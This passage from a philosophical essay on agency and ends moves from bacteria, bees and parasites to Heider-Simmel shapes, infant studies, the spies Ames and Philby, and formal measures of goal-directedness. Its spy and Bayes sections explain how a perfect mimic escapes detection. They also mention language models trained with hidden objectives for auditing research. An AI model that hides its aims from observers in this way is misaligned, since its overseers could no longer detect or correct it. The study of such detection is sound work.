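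The sceptic is right that we can predict more from the mechanism than from the goal. Someone who knew only that bacteria seek food would wrongly predict how they respond to Adler's useless chemicals. It doesn't follow that bacteria have no ends, since we could presumably also predict more from a complete account of a person's neurons than from her goals, and we wouldn't conclude that she had no goals. Fulda could add that selection favoured these receptors because they usually led bacteria to food, so an explanation of why bacteria have them must mention what is good for bacteria. Still, this shows only that chemotaxis is *for* getting food, as hearts are for pumping blood. A bacterium satisfies step 4 about as clearly as anything does, but few people would say that it intends to eat.

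### Ends that serve somebody else

The bacterium suggests that having a self-serving end isn't enough for intentions. Other organisms raise the question of whether such an end is even necessary, because much of what they do isn't good for them. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas* (Marcos, 2023) criticises Jonas for leaving reproduction out of his account, an omission that matters in cases like the salmon's. Korsgaard includes reproduction in an organism's function, but then the organism works to preserve its form, or kind of life, which can continue in other individuals after the organism dies.

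A worker honeybee usually has no offspring. When she stings a bear, her barbed sting lodges in its skin and tears out of her body, killing her. William Hamilton explained in 1964 how such behaviour could evolve. A gene for helping a relative can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *r* measures how closely they are related. For human brothers and sisters *r* is one half, so a gene that led someone to give up one child could spread if it gave a sibling more than two extra. A worker bee gives up very little by dying, because she probably would not have reproduced anyway, and she may save the queen and thousands of sisters.

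Hamilton's rule explains that bees sting because stinging helps copies of their genes in other bees. This doesn't show that stinging is good for the bee that does it. But the self whose good matters could instead be the colony, with the bee like one of its cells. Barandiaran and colleagues allow agents to exist at several levels, and a colony that feeds itself and keeps its nest warm could reasonably count as one.

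But a cell can be part of a larger body and still pursue something. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes a film that the biologist David Rogers made in the 1950s of a neutrophil, a human immune cell, crawling among red blood cells after a single bacterium. The bacterium zigzags, and the neutrophil keeps changing course until it catches and engulfs it. Neutrophils live briefly and often die soon after engulfing bacteria. The chase protects the person the neutrophil belongs to, but the neutrophil does the chasing. Likewise, the bee finds the bear and attacks it, even if the sting benefits only the colony.

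Parasites provide a clearer case of behaviour directed at a result that doesn't serve the animal itself. The larva of a Costa Rican wasp lives on the abdomen of an orb-weaving spider and sucks its blood. On the night the larva will kill it, the spider repeats a few early steps of web-building over and over instead of spinning its usual round web. This produces a strong platform from which the larva will hang its cocoon. The biologist William Eberhard reported in 2000 that spiders still built such webs when he removed the larva shortly beforehand. So by then something inside the spider was directing its behaviour towards building a web that was useful only to the wasp. If steering towards a result is enough to have an end, then building that web was an end of the spider's.

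The lancet liver fluke, a parasitic worm, shows that an organism can also benefit from a result without working towards it. Its larvae infect an ant, and one of them settles in the ant's head, where it seems to alter the ant's behaviour. On cool evenings the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws on it, where a grazing sheep may swallow the ant and the flukes. The flukes in the ant's abdomen need to reach a sheep, but they don't have to do anything to make the ant climb, and nothing suggests that they keep track of whether it does. The fluke in the head usually can't infect the sheep, so it usually gains nothing from the climb.

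We could reasonably call the ant on its blade of grass a tool of the flukes, much as the robo-rat is a tool of the people who control its electrodes. But the same ant carries food and avoids danger during the day, and we wouldn't call it a tool then. Something can be a tool with respect to one of its ends and an agent with respect to others.

### People who give up their lives

None of these animals knows what it will lose by its behaviour, but people sometimes do. Korsgaard imagines a gentle and generous young man who sacrifices his life for others. She thinks he chose well, but that we can't comfortably say he achieved his own good. Aristotle claimed that someone who dies in battle gets a great good for himself, because he prefers a year of noble life to many years of humdrum existence. Korsgaard finds this absurd, since a brave man who survived would not have to live a humdrum life.

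Getting what one wants is not the same as benefiting, so the link between ends and benefit also can't be defended by saying that the man wanted to save the others and got what he wanted. If the two were the same, step 4 would add nothing to the requirement that an agent have ends. Nor can we say that he did it for the satisfaction, since a man who throws himself on a grenade will not be alive to feel it. And as Joseph Butler pointed out in the eighteenth century, people can get satisfaction from helping others only if they already care about something besides their own satisfaction.

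Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent's norms may come from psychological or cultural forms of life as well as from its biological needs. They could therefore reply that a firefighter who goes back into a burning house for a child may be maintaining her identity as a firefighter. Some people may think about what they do in this way. But if she dies, she will have no identity left to maintain, and she may be thinking only about the child.

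The rescue is the firefighter's own end because she holds it and acts on it, whether or not it is good for her. This is consistent even with Korsgaard's claim that everything good must be good for someone, because that someone doesn't have to be the person acting.

### A wholly selfless agent

A defender of step 4 can accept everything in the last two sections, because the step requires only that some of an agent's ends serve itself, not all of them. The bee, the spider and the firefighter all meet this requirement, since each feeds itself. To refute the step, we need an agent with no self-serving ends, and biology is unlikely to provide one, since an organism that did nothing to keep itself alive would soon die.

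So we have to imagine one. Suppose a creature on a remote coast keeps a lamp burning to warn ships off the rocks. It doesn't eat or age, it feels neither pleasure nor pain, and it cares about surviving only because nobody else would tend the lamp. It learns when storms come, tries different fuels, and lies to the wreckers who want the lamp out. Nobody made it or gives it orders, and the sailors don't know it exists.

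The lamp-keeper is not a tool in the ordinary sense, because it has no maker and, in the relevant sense, no user. The sailors benefit from what it does, but people also benefit from rain without using the clouds as tools. So even if the lamp-keeper is not an agent, its lack of self-serving ends does not by itself show that it is a tool.

The defender could restrict the step to things that somebody made. Dennett's robot would then be a tool, because it looks after itself only for the sleeper's sake. But suppose its builder had also made it fond of sunlight, and sunbathing was good for it. The robot would then have a self-serving end and would pass the test. Yet it would plan, bargain and protect the capsule exactly as before. It is hard to see how adding this end could make those actions the robot's own rather than the sleeper's.

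The defender might instead count refuelling as self-serving, since it keeps the robot running. The robot would then pass the test even if it never sunbathed, but so would a vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger.

Jonas would probably say that the lamp-keeper is impossible. Without needs, nothing could matter to it, so the lamp going out would be an event but not a failure. This is the best reply, and the example may seem convincing partly because we picture the creature as a kind of person who is concerned for the sailors. But even if agency requires concern, it need not be concern for oneself. A mother who has swallowed poison and has an hour to live can spend it making sure that her children are safe. Her own survival is no longer at stake, but what happens still matters to her. Jonas can say that she can care about her children only because she is a living thing that has always had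 needs of its own. That may be true of every creature that has ever cared about anything, but it is a claim about where caring comes from, and it doesn't imply that she must also care about herself.

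## Evidence from human observers: moving shapes and spies

We picture the lamp-keeper as a kind of person after reading only a few sentences about what it does. People do much the same with a piece of cardboard if it moves in the right way. They can also share an office with a spy for years without noticing his real aim. In step 2 of the test, someone has to identify a thing's ends, so it matters how easily people imagine ends or overlook real ones.

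### Two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed groups of undergraduate women a film about two and a half minutes long. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard cutouts a short distance on a glass plate between exposures.

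They asked the first group, 34 women, only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The two men fight, the couple get away, and the first man smashes up his house in a rage. The remaining woman wrote mostly about rectangles and circular motion, but she too called the large triangle "he" by the end of her report.

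Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the shapes as people, and asked them questions such as why the triangles fought. Thirty-five of the 36 called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. The experiment shows how closely viewers agree about the details, but it can't show that they see people without prompting.

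A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. Near the end of the original film, the large triangle follows the other two shapes around the house, and viewers said it was chasing them. In the reversed film, the other two follow the large triangle. Of the thirteen viewers who mentioned this scene, four thought the smaller shapes were chasing the large triangle and five thought it was leading them, including one who took it for a landlord showing his house to possible tenants.

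Running the film backwards didn't give the cardboard an interest in finding tenants. But the viewers weren't necessarily wrong. Someone who writes that a triangle is a bully may not believe it any more than someone who calls a cartoon mouse clever. For *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, an attempt to repeat the study 75 years later, researchers first made 32 new films, each designed to depict a social plot. A viewer who says that one shape is chasing another may have correctly identified what the film-maker wanted to show. That end belongs to the film-maker, as the end of holding coffee belongs to the drinker.

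### A circle and a barrier

Adults have seen a great many cartoons, so they may have learned to treat moving shapes as characters. One-year-olds have seen far fewer. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested 12-month-old infants by measuring how long they looked at a screen. Infants gradually lose interest in a scene that repeats, and tend to look longer again when something surprises them. In outline, the experiment went like this:

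1. One group of infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier and touch a larger circle. A control group saw the same jump with nothing in the way.
2. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters took the barrier away.
3. The infants then saw the small circle make the same jump as before, and also saw it go straight to the larger circle.

The infants in the first group looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. The control group looked at both for the same amount of time, so the jump was not just more interesting to watch. The first group apparently expected the circle to take the straight path once nothing blocked it. In related experiments, nine-month-olds responded the same way but six-month-olds did not.

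In 1998 Amanda Woodward published a similar study with a human arm in place of the circle. Infants watched the arm reach for one of two side-by-side toys. After they had lost interest, Woodward swapped the toys. The hand then either went to the same place and grasped the other toy, or went to the new place and grasped the same toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, as if the change of toy mattered more to them than the change of path. Five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly. Nine-month-olds did not show the pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy.

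Csibra (2003) points out in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that the infants in Woodward's study may have linked the hand with the toy without thinking that the hand was reaching *in order to* get it. The barrier experiment is better evidence that infants connect a movement with its purpose, since they had to notice that the jump no longer served one.

Gergely and his colleagues originally concluded that infants take Dennett's intentional stance and treat the circle as a rational thing with beliefs and desires. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, replied that the infants had attributed only a goal to the circle. They objected that if a thing had to be rational to count as having intentions, there could be no irrational agents. A man who walks backwards, or cleans his glasses without looking up as he walks,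 still has a destination. They also denied that something has to *believe* that turning left will help before it can turn left to follow its target.

The following year Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, defended a more modest view. They compared two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by something in the chicken's mind. They argued that an infant needs only the first kind of explanation. She has to judge whether the movement is an efficient way to reach the final position, given the obstacles. If she knows two of these three things, she can infer the third. Csibra reports that 12-month-olds watched a ball jump over an area hidden by a screen, and looked longer if the experimenters then removed the screen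 to reveal nothing there.

If Csibra and Gergely are right, infants identify ends before they understand intentions, which is also the order used in the test. They predicted that autistic children, who often have difficulty attributing beliefs to others, could still recognise goals. Csibra later reported studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as typical children did.

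But the infants' method works only for agents whose beliefs are true. The man who walks to a tap because he has mistaken it for a shower would mislead an infant, who has only the real tap to go on and would conclude that he wanted a drink. Csibra and Gergely think children also need the ideas of belief and desire to understand people who are mistaken or pretending.

### What sets off the attribution

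One cue to agency is that a thing moves by itself. David Premack proposed in 1990 that infants treat anything self-propelled as having intentions. Csibra reports that 12-month-olds are more likely to attribute goals to a shape that seems to start moving on its own than to one that another object launches. Adults are sensitive to the same cue. Heider and Simmel's viewers always said that the triangle moved the door, not the reverse, even though the two moved together. Heider and Simmel thought this was because the door moved only when one of the shapes was touching it.

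When Csibra and Gergely removed every sign of self-movement from their animations, infants still attributed a goal as long as the path was efficient. Premack and Premack add two more cues, a consistent direction and movement that is more vigorous or frequent than usual. Infants also notice whether a thing responds to others. Beier and Carey (2013) found evidence that infants use one process when something responds to them and a different, more context-sensitive process when they watch it respond to somebody else.

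Infants can sensibly rely on these cues, since the animals and people around them move by themselves, go round obstacles and respond to one another. But the experiments are evidence about the infants, not the circle. The circle was programmed to jump, and the control group saw it make the same jump when there was no barrier. It would have jumped into a wall if the programmer had drawn one in the wrong place. If the infants who saw the barrier thought the circle jumped to get past it, they were wrong.

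The homing torpedo shows the same cues, but it does turn when the noise moves. An observer who only watches a recording can't tell the torpedo from the circle. She would have to move the noise or the barrier and see what happened. Heider and Simmel made no claim about whether their viewers were right. Their stated aim was to find out how the response depended on what was on the screen, which was enough for a study of perception.

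### People who disagree about a chatbot

Adults don't always agree about what has agency, even when they can interact with it. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) mentions a 2024 experiment by Fabian Anicker and Golo Flaßhoff in which people talked to chatbots and then filled in a questionnaire. Some described the chatbot in terms that suggested it was an agent, and others did not. If they were talking to much the same kind of system, then either some of them were mistaken or there was no fact about whether it was an agent.

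Timaite and Castelle prefer the second possibility. They argue that agency is a status people give a thing in particular social settings, not a property it has in some quantity. They therefore want researchers to ask when people start treating an AI system as an agent, and who gains when they do. Like Lewis, they suspect that companies could use talk of AI agents to shift blame for harm away from themselves.

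Timaite and Castelle ask a good question, and only studies of observers can answer it. But if being an agent depended only on what observers attribute, the large triangle would have been an agent for 33 of the 34 women in the first group. Timaite and Castelle could fairly reply that none of the women held the triangle responsible for anything. Their view is harder to reconcile with ends that nobody attributes to a person while he is pursuing them.

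### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years and spied for Moscow during the last nine of them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), his colleagues saw an officer who was good with some kinds of paperwork, late with the rest, and often drunk. His superiors in Ankara thought he was unsuited to field work, while those in New York rated him highly. In 1976, on his way to meet a Soviet source, he left a briefcase of classified papers on the subway. In Mexico City he once had a traffic accident and was too drunk to answer the police's questions. He also fell in love there with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat whom the CIA was paying for information. He broke the rules by not reporting the relationship, though some of his colleagues knew about it.

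A routine security check in February 1983 found no serious problem with alcohol. That September the CIA made him head of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, where part of his job was to work out whether Moscow had discovered any of the agency's sources.

All this happened before Ames began spying in April 1985. A week after the Senate report came out, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994), accused the CIA of ignoring "a crescendo of evidence" that it had a traitor, and included his drunkenness and missing reports among the signs. But he had been drinking and neglecting his reports for years before he had anything to hide, so these habits were good reasons to keep him away from secrets but weak evidence that he was a spy. Ames told the committee's chairman that other people in his directorate had much worse problems with alcohol.

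His money was better evidence. He earned less than $70,000 a year, but he paid cash for a $540,000 house and bought a new Jaguar. Colleagues had an innocent explanation for this too, because they believed that Rosario came from a rich family. In December 1990 someone at the CIA wrote a memo about his unexplained wealth, but the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later reprinted the memo. He passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991. The CIA had begun losing its Soviet sources in 1985, but for a time investigators could blame some of the losses on Edward Lee Howard, a former officer who defected that year.

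The CIA knew about Ames's lunches with an official from the Soviet embassy and had approved them as a way of sizing up a possible source. Ames was using them to hand over documents. Someone at the next table would have seen a CIA officer cultivating a Soviet diplomat, as he was supposed to do. In 1992 investigators compared the dates of the lunches with his bank records and found large cash deposits soon after them. The FBI opened its own investigation the next year, and agents searching his rubbish found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá.

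The Soviet authorities had executed at least ten of the sources Ames betrayed. A judge sentenced him to life in prison for what he had been doing since 1985, including the years before anyone found out. Timaite and Castelle could point out that everyone had always regarded him as an agent in their sense, and held him responsible for his late accounts. But he was selling secrets for money throughout those nine years, and he had that end whether or not anyone attributed it to him.

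### Kim Philby

Kim Philby was a much better officer than Ames, and hid his purpose for much longer. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, soon after he left Cambridge, where he had been an open socialist with communist friends. He then built the opposite reputation by joining a society that promoted friendship with Nazi Germany and reporting on the Spanish Civil War from Franco's side. Franco gave him a medal.

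MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, hired Philby in 1940. The nearest thing to a check on his politics was a conversation in which his father told a senior officer, Valentine Vivian, that Philby's communism had been schoolboy nonsense. Vivian later explained that he had known Philby's family. By 1944 Philby ran the section that worked against Soviet intelligence.

The following year Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet official in Istanbul, offered to tell the British the names of Soviet agents in London, and said that one of them ran a counterintelligence department. The offer reached Philby, who warned Moscow, arranged to handle the case himself, and travelled to Istanbul slowly enough that Volkov had disappeared by the time he arrived. To Philby's colleagues, the delay looked like the usual muddle with flights and permissions. *A Spy Among Friends* (Ben Macintyre, 2014) tells this story.

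In 1951 two of Philby's friends, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Moscow just before British investigators were due to question Maclean. Suspicion fell on Philby, who had been sharing his house in Washington with Burgess, and he had to leave MI6. But he did not confess under interrogation, and in 1955 the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that he had no reason to conclude that Philby had betrayed his country. MI6 was soon using him again in Beirut, where he worked as a journalist. Flora Solomon, an old friend of his, finally persuaded the service of his guilt in 1962, when she revealed that he had tried to recruit her in the 1930s. Another friend, the MI6 officer Nicholas Elliott, went to Beirut in January 1963 and got a partial confession. Philby escaped to the Soviet Union a few days later.

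Philby's colleagues could have watched him at his desk for another ten years without learning what Solomon knew. He wanted to do well in the anti-Soviet section as much as any loyal officer would have, because a promotion gave him more secrets to send to Moscow. For both Philby and Ames, the decisive evidence came from outside the office, where they had not been able to behave exactly like everybody else. Philby had once had to ask people to join him, and Ames had to put his money somewhere.

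Being more suspicious of everyone can also lead to mistakes. James Angleton, who became the CIA's head of counterintelligence, had lunched regularly with Philby in Washington, regarded him as a friend, and failed to see that he was working for the Soviets. In the 1960s Angleton became convinced that there was a Soviet agent inside the CIA, and he attributed that end to loyal officers who didn't have it. His hunt damaged several of their careers, and the agency later compensated some of them.

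### The clerk who has an ordinary year

A made-up case shows how a careful observer could be right to trust a spy. Suppose a security officer starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a certain clerk is a spy. A loyal clerk has an ordinary day, with nothing odd about it, with probability 0.99. A spy is almost as good at this and has one with probability 0.985. To take account of what she sees, the officer can use Bayes' rule in the form that deals with odds:

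new odds = old odds × P(what she saw, if he is a spy) / P(what she saw, if he is loyal)

She starts with odds of 1 to 99. Each ordinary day multiplies the odds by 0.985/0.99, or about 0.995, which barely changes them, but 200 ordinary days multiply them by about 0.36. Then she sees something 200 times more likely from a spy than from a loyal clerk, perhaps a large cash deposit after an unexplained meeting.

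| What the officer has seen | Odds that the clerk is a spy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 200 ordinary days | About 1 to 273 | About 0.4% |
| 200 ordinary days and then the odd event | About 1 to 1.4 | About 42% |

The clerk in this story is a spy, yet the officer's suspicion falls by more than half, although she has made no mistake. Even after the odd event, she thinks he is probably loyal. If she had seen it on his first day, she would have put the chance that he was a spy at about 67%.

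The calculation treats each day as independent evidence, so it probably overstates how much the officer learns from the 200 days. A spy who covers his tracks well on Monday is likely to do it well on Tuesday too, so the officer learns less from Tuesday than she did from Monday.

Now suppose the spy is a perfect mimic who, like a loyal clerk, has an ordinary day with probability 0.99. Each day then multiplies the odds that he is a spy by exactly 1, so after twenty years the officer still thinks there is a 1% chance that he is one, as she did at the start. A real spy can't mimic a loyal clerk in everything, because he has to copy a document or meet somebody at some point, but he only has to do so where the officer is looking. Formal results about inferring goals confirm that even complete records of behaviour may not be enough to determine what something is after.

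Angleton made a different mistake. If an observer decides that a good spy would have an unusually clean record, and treats each ordinary day as further evidence of guilt, the clerk can do nothing to clear himself. Treating ordinary days as evidence of guilt would be reasonable only if spies had more of them than loyal clerks.

### Super-spartans

Ames's colleagues missed one of his ends, but they never doubted that he had some. They thought he wanted a promotion, a drink and a quiet afternoon, and they were probably right. We need a different example to show that observers can miss a thing's ends altogether.

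A stroke in the brainstem can leave someone awake and thinking but unable to move anything except her eyes. Doctors have sometimes thought such patients were unconscious until somebody, often a relative, noticed them trying to answer questions with their eyes. Before that, a patient might have wanted the window shut, and nobody in the room would have known that she wanted anything.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam went further in "Brains and Behavior" (1963). He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who have learned, for reasons they think important, to suppress every outward sign of pain. They don't wince, scream or grit their teeth. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does, but if they mention it, they do so in a pleasant, level voice. Putnam then imagined people who won't even mention pain. They claim not to know what the word means, and their children are born knowing how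 to behave like the adults.

Putnam was arguing against the view that being in pain is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. If his story makes sense, a whole community can have pains that nobody ever shows. He compared pain to a disease such as polio. Doctors first recognise polio by its symptoms, but the word refers to the cause of those symptoms, so someone can have polio without them. Similarly, wanting pain to stop normally causes people to do something about it, but a super-spartan can want this and do nothing that anyone would notice.

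A behaviourist can reply that the super-spartans do have the disposition, since they would scream if they didn't want to hide their pain. This is probably true of Putnam's first community, whose members find it a great effort to keep still. But the reply explains one mental state, pain, by appealing to another, the wish to hide it, and Chisholm and Geach had already raised this difficulty. And if nothing could remove that wish, the disposition to scream would never show in their behaviour.

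Spies are less of a problem for Dennett than super-spartans are. Anyone who could follow Philby everywhere would predict his behaviour far better by supposing that he worked for Moscow, so his loyalty to Moscow affected what he did, even though most people didn't see the difference. The most secretive super-spartans behave in public and in private as if they felt nothing. Dennett could refuse to say that they want the pain to stop, or he could reply that the story is less clear than it sounds. But Putnam thought that scientists might still detect the pain by learning to read brain signals. If they did, we would surely say that they had discovered pain that was already there.

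### When a failed search is good evidence

Failing to find an end is evidence that there is none, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to reveal one. The 200 ordinary days lowered the officer's suspicion because a spy was slightly more likely than an innocent clerk to slip up. If spies slipped up every other day, a month of ordinary days would almost clear the clerk.

People have pushed, blocked, heated and dropped coffee cups for a very long time. If cups steered towards anything, somebody would have noticed by now. A cup that hid its ends would have to act like a spy, who keeps track of who is watching, foresees what they would find odd, and changes what he does accordingly. Hiding would then be one of the cup's ends, and nothing in a piece of china looks capable of pursuing it. The patient who can't move isn't hiding anything, but she has a human brain and wanted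 things the day before, which gives us independent reasons to think she might want something now.

The existence of spies is therefore a reason to be cautious about things that could tell what their observers expect and act on it, which may include some machines, but not a reason to suspect every object of having secret purposes. Researchers have already trained language models with hidden objectives to see whether auditors can find those objectives.

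The same caution applies to the clerk. If an officer can't say what the clerk is after, she shouldn't accuse him of anything, but she also shouldn't write in his file that he isn't after anything, because he may already have been a spy when she opened it.

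## Mathematical definitions of goal-directedness and their limits

The security officer used Bayes' rule to decide between two views of a clerk, but she never doubted that he had ends of some kind. An observer can use the same rule to decide whether a thing has ends at all. She has to describe how it would probably behave if it did and if it didn't. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to make these descriptions exact.

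### Ten trials and four cells

Suppose something moves around a board and always comes to rest in one of four cells. An experimenter rearranges some obstacles before each trial, and in ten trials out of ten the thing ends up in the north-east cell. One hypothesis is that it is trying to reach that cell and succeeds 90% of the time. Another is that it stops in a random cell, and so reaches this one 25% of the time. The results favour the goal over chance by a factor of

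(0.9 / 0.25)^10 = 3.6^10 ≈ 366,000

If the observer started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the thing had this goal, the odds are now about 366 to 1.

These odds are too high if she chose the north-east cell only after seeing where the thing went. If her hypothesis was only that its goal was one of the four cells, she should have divided her initial confidence equally among them, which makes the final odds about 91 to 1.

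A more serious problem is that the factor of 366,000 only measures how badly chance explains the results, and chance is not the only alternative to a goal. If the board slopes down to the north-east, a marble might end up there 99% of the time, which would make ten successes about 2.6 times as likely as they are on the hypothesis of a goal. To rule out a slope, she would have to tilt the board the other way or put down obstacles that would trap a marble.

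### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based explanations with a wide range of mechanical ones. It considers a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. A *device* follows a rule that determines its next output directly from what has happened so far. We describe an *agent* by naming a goal and assuming that the agent usually does whatever best achieves it.

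Let x be the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs. M_d(y | x) is the probability of those outputs given those inputs, averaged over all the devices under consideration, with more weight on the devices that were more plausible beforehand. M_g(y | x) is the same kind of average over agents with different goals. If the system was equally likely to be an agent or a device at the start, then

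P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

In the ideal version, a device that takes n bits to describe gets a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves its weight. This is why a falling stone is not an agent. Newton's laws briefly explain why it follows a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". A network that plays Go is at the other extreme, because a mechanical description would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary parameters, while "it is trying to win" takes only a few words.

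Orseau and colleagues tried a simplified version on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agents they considered each wanted to reach one of the balloons. The devices chose each move by looking only at the cell in front and the previous move. The results included these:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
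| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned back towards the green one. Treating the triangle as a device explained this path better than treating it as an agent with a single fixed goal, so Orseau and colleagues had to include agents that occasionally change goals to avoid misclassifying it as a device.

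The answer also depends on which goals the observer considers. Someone jogging round a park for exercise runs in circles too, and an observer who can think of no goal except reaching a balloon will call her a device. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability of agency is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. A low probability may therefore show only that the observer has not thought of the right goal.

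### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so that nothing could stop the water better, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

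In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. It chooses to go left or right, and with probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go. Otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Suppose experimenters change q to 0.1 and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it was going right to get the cheese, it will start going left. It should also go left if they leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25. A clockwork mouse would keep going right in both cases.

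Experimenters can also use this method to distinguish ends from means. Suppose they start handing out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure that varies one feature of the situation at a time, records what the system responds to, and works out which variables are its decisions and which are its ends. They prove that the procedure gives the right answer, assuming that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenters can make all the changes they need.

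This definition is stricter than one based on feedback. A thermostat corrects for an open window, but if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would switch the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count a thermostat as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Similarly, if engineers train a program by rewarding good results and then stop it from learning, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally isn't.

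By the same reasoning, a coffee cup together with its potter would be an agent, since the potter would have used another material if coffee dissolved china. But only the potter adapts in this case. If we count the creation process, we learn only that the larger system contains an agent, which we already knew.

A system may also fail to adapt even though it has a goal. Someone driving a car with reversed steering would probably crash before she got used to it, even though she was trying to stay on the road. *Discovering Agents* allows for this by requiring that the agent know about the change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on this definition, including the condition that the agent know about the change. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how robustly a system adapts across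 a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. This seems better than a yes-or-no test, because a chess program may adapt very well when playing chess but not at all in other environments.

### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also wanted a measure that comes in degrees. They noticed that the procedure in *Discovering Agents* relies on labelling some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and that it can find an agent in one version of a causal model and none in an equivalent version without the labels. Their own measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is based on Dennett's idea that we can ascribe a goal to something to the extent that this helps us predict it.

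Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its supposed *utility function* U gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To predict what a mouse with this goal would do, MacDermott and colleagues assume that it behaves as randomly as it can while doing as well as it does on average. This means that it takes an action d with probability proportional to

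exp(β × E[U | d])

where E[U | d] is the utility it can expect from d, and β measures how reliably it takes the better action. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always goes to the cheese. For the 80% mouse, the best fit is β = ln 2. In a simple problem like this one, the measure is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (ln π_β(D) − ln(1/n))]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, and E_π is an average over what the mouse does when following it. D is the option it takes at a decision, and the sum runs over all its decisions. π_β(D) is the probability that the model gave to that option, and n is the number of options. So MEG measures how much better the hypothesis of a goal predicts the mouse than random guessing does. For the 80% mouse, it is

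0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because a mouse that avoids the cheese every time isn't doing so by accident, but they mention that one could give it a negative score instead.

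If nobody knows the goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small simulated world where a program had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the program's actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier task provides less evidence that something is trying to do it. But the highest score they could find stayed between 32 and 36, because the program always went to the nearest part of the target, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real one. Similarly, if a woman always used the nearest of four postboxes, we could wrongly conclude that she cared about that postbox in particular.

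MacDermott and colleagues also point out that the score depends on which variables someone chooses to measure. If a system pursues something nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues propose a way to tell which effects of an action someone intended, such as whether Davidson flipped the switch to turn on the light or to alert the prowler. A person intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for them, had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Davidson intended to turn on the light, because he would have had no reason to touch the switch if the light were sure to come on anyway. He didn't intend to alert the prowler, since he would still have wanted the light even if the prowler were sure to be alerted.

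In one of their own examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Ignoring some refinements for multiple outcomes and chance, he intended a set of outcomes Y if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as under π)

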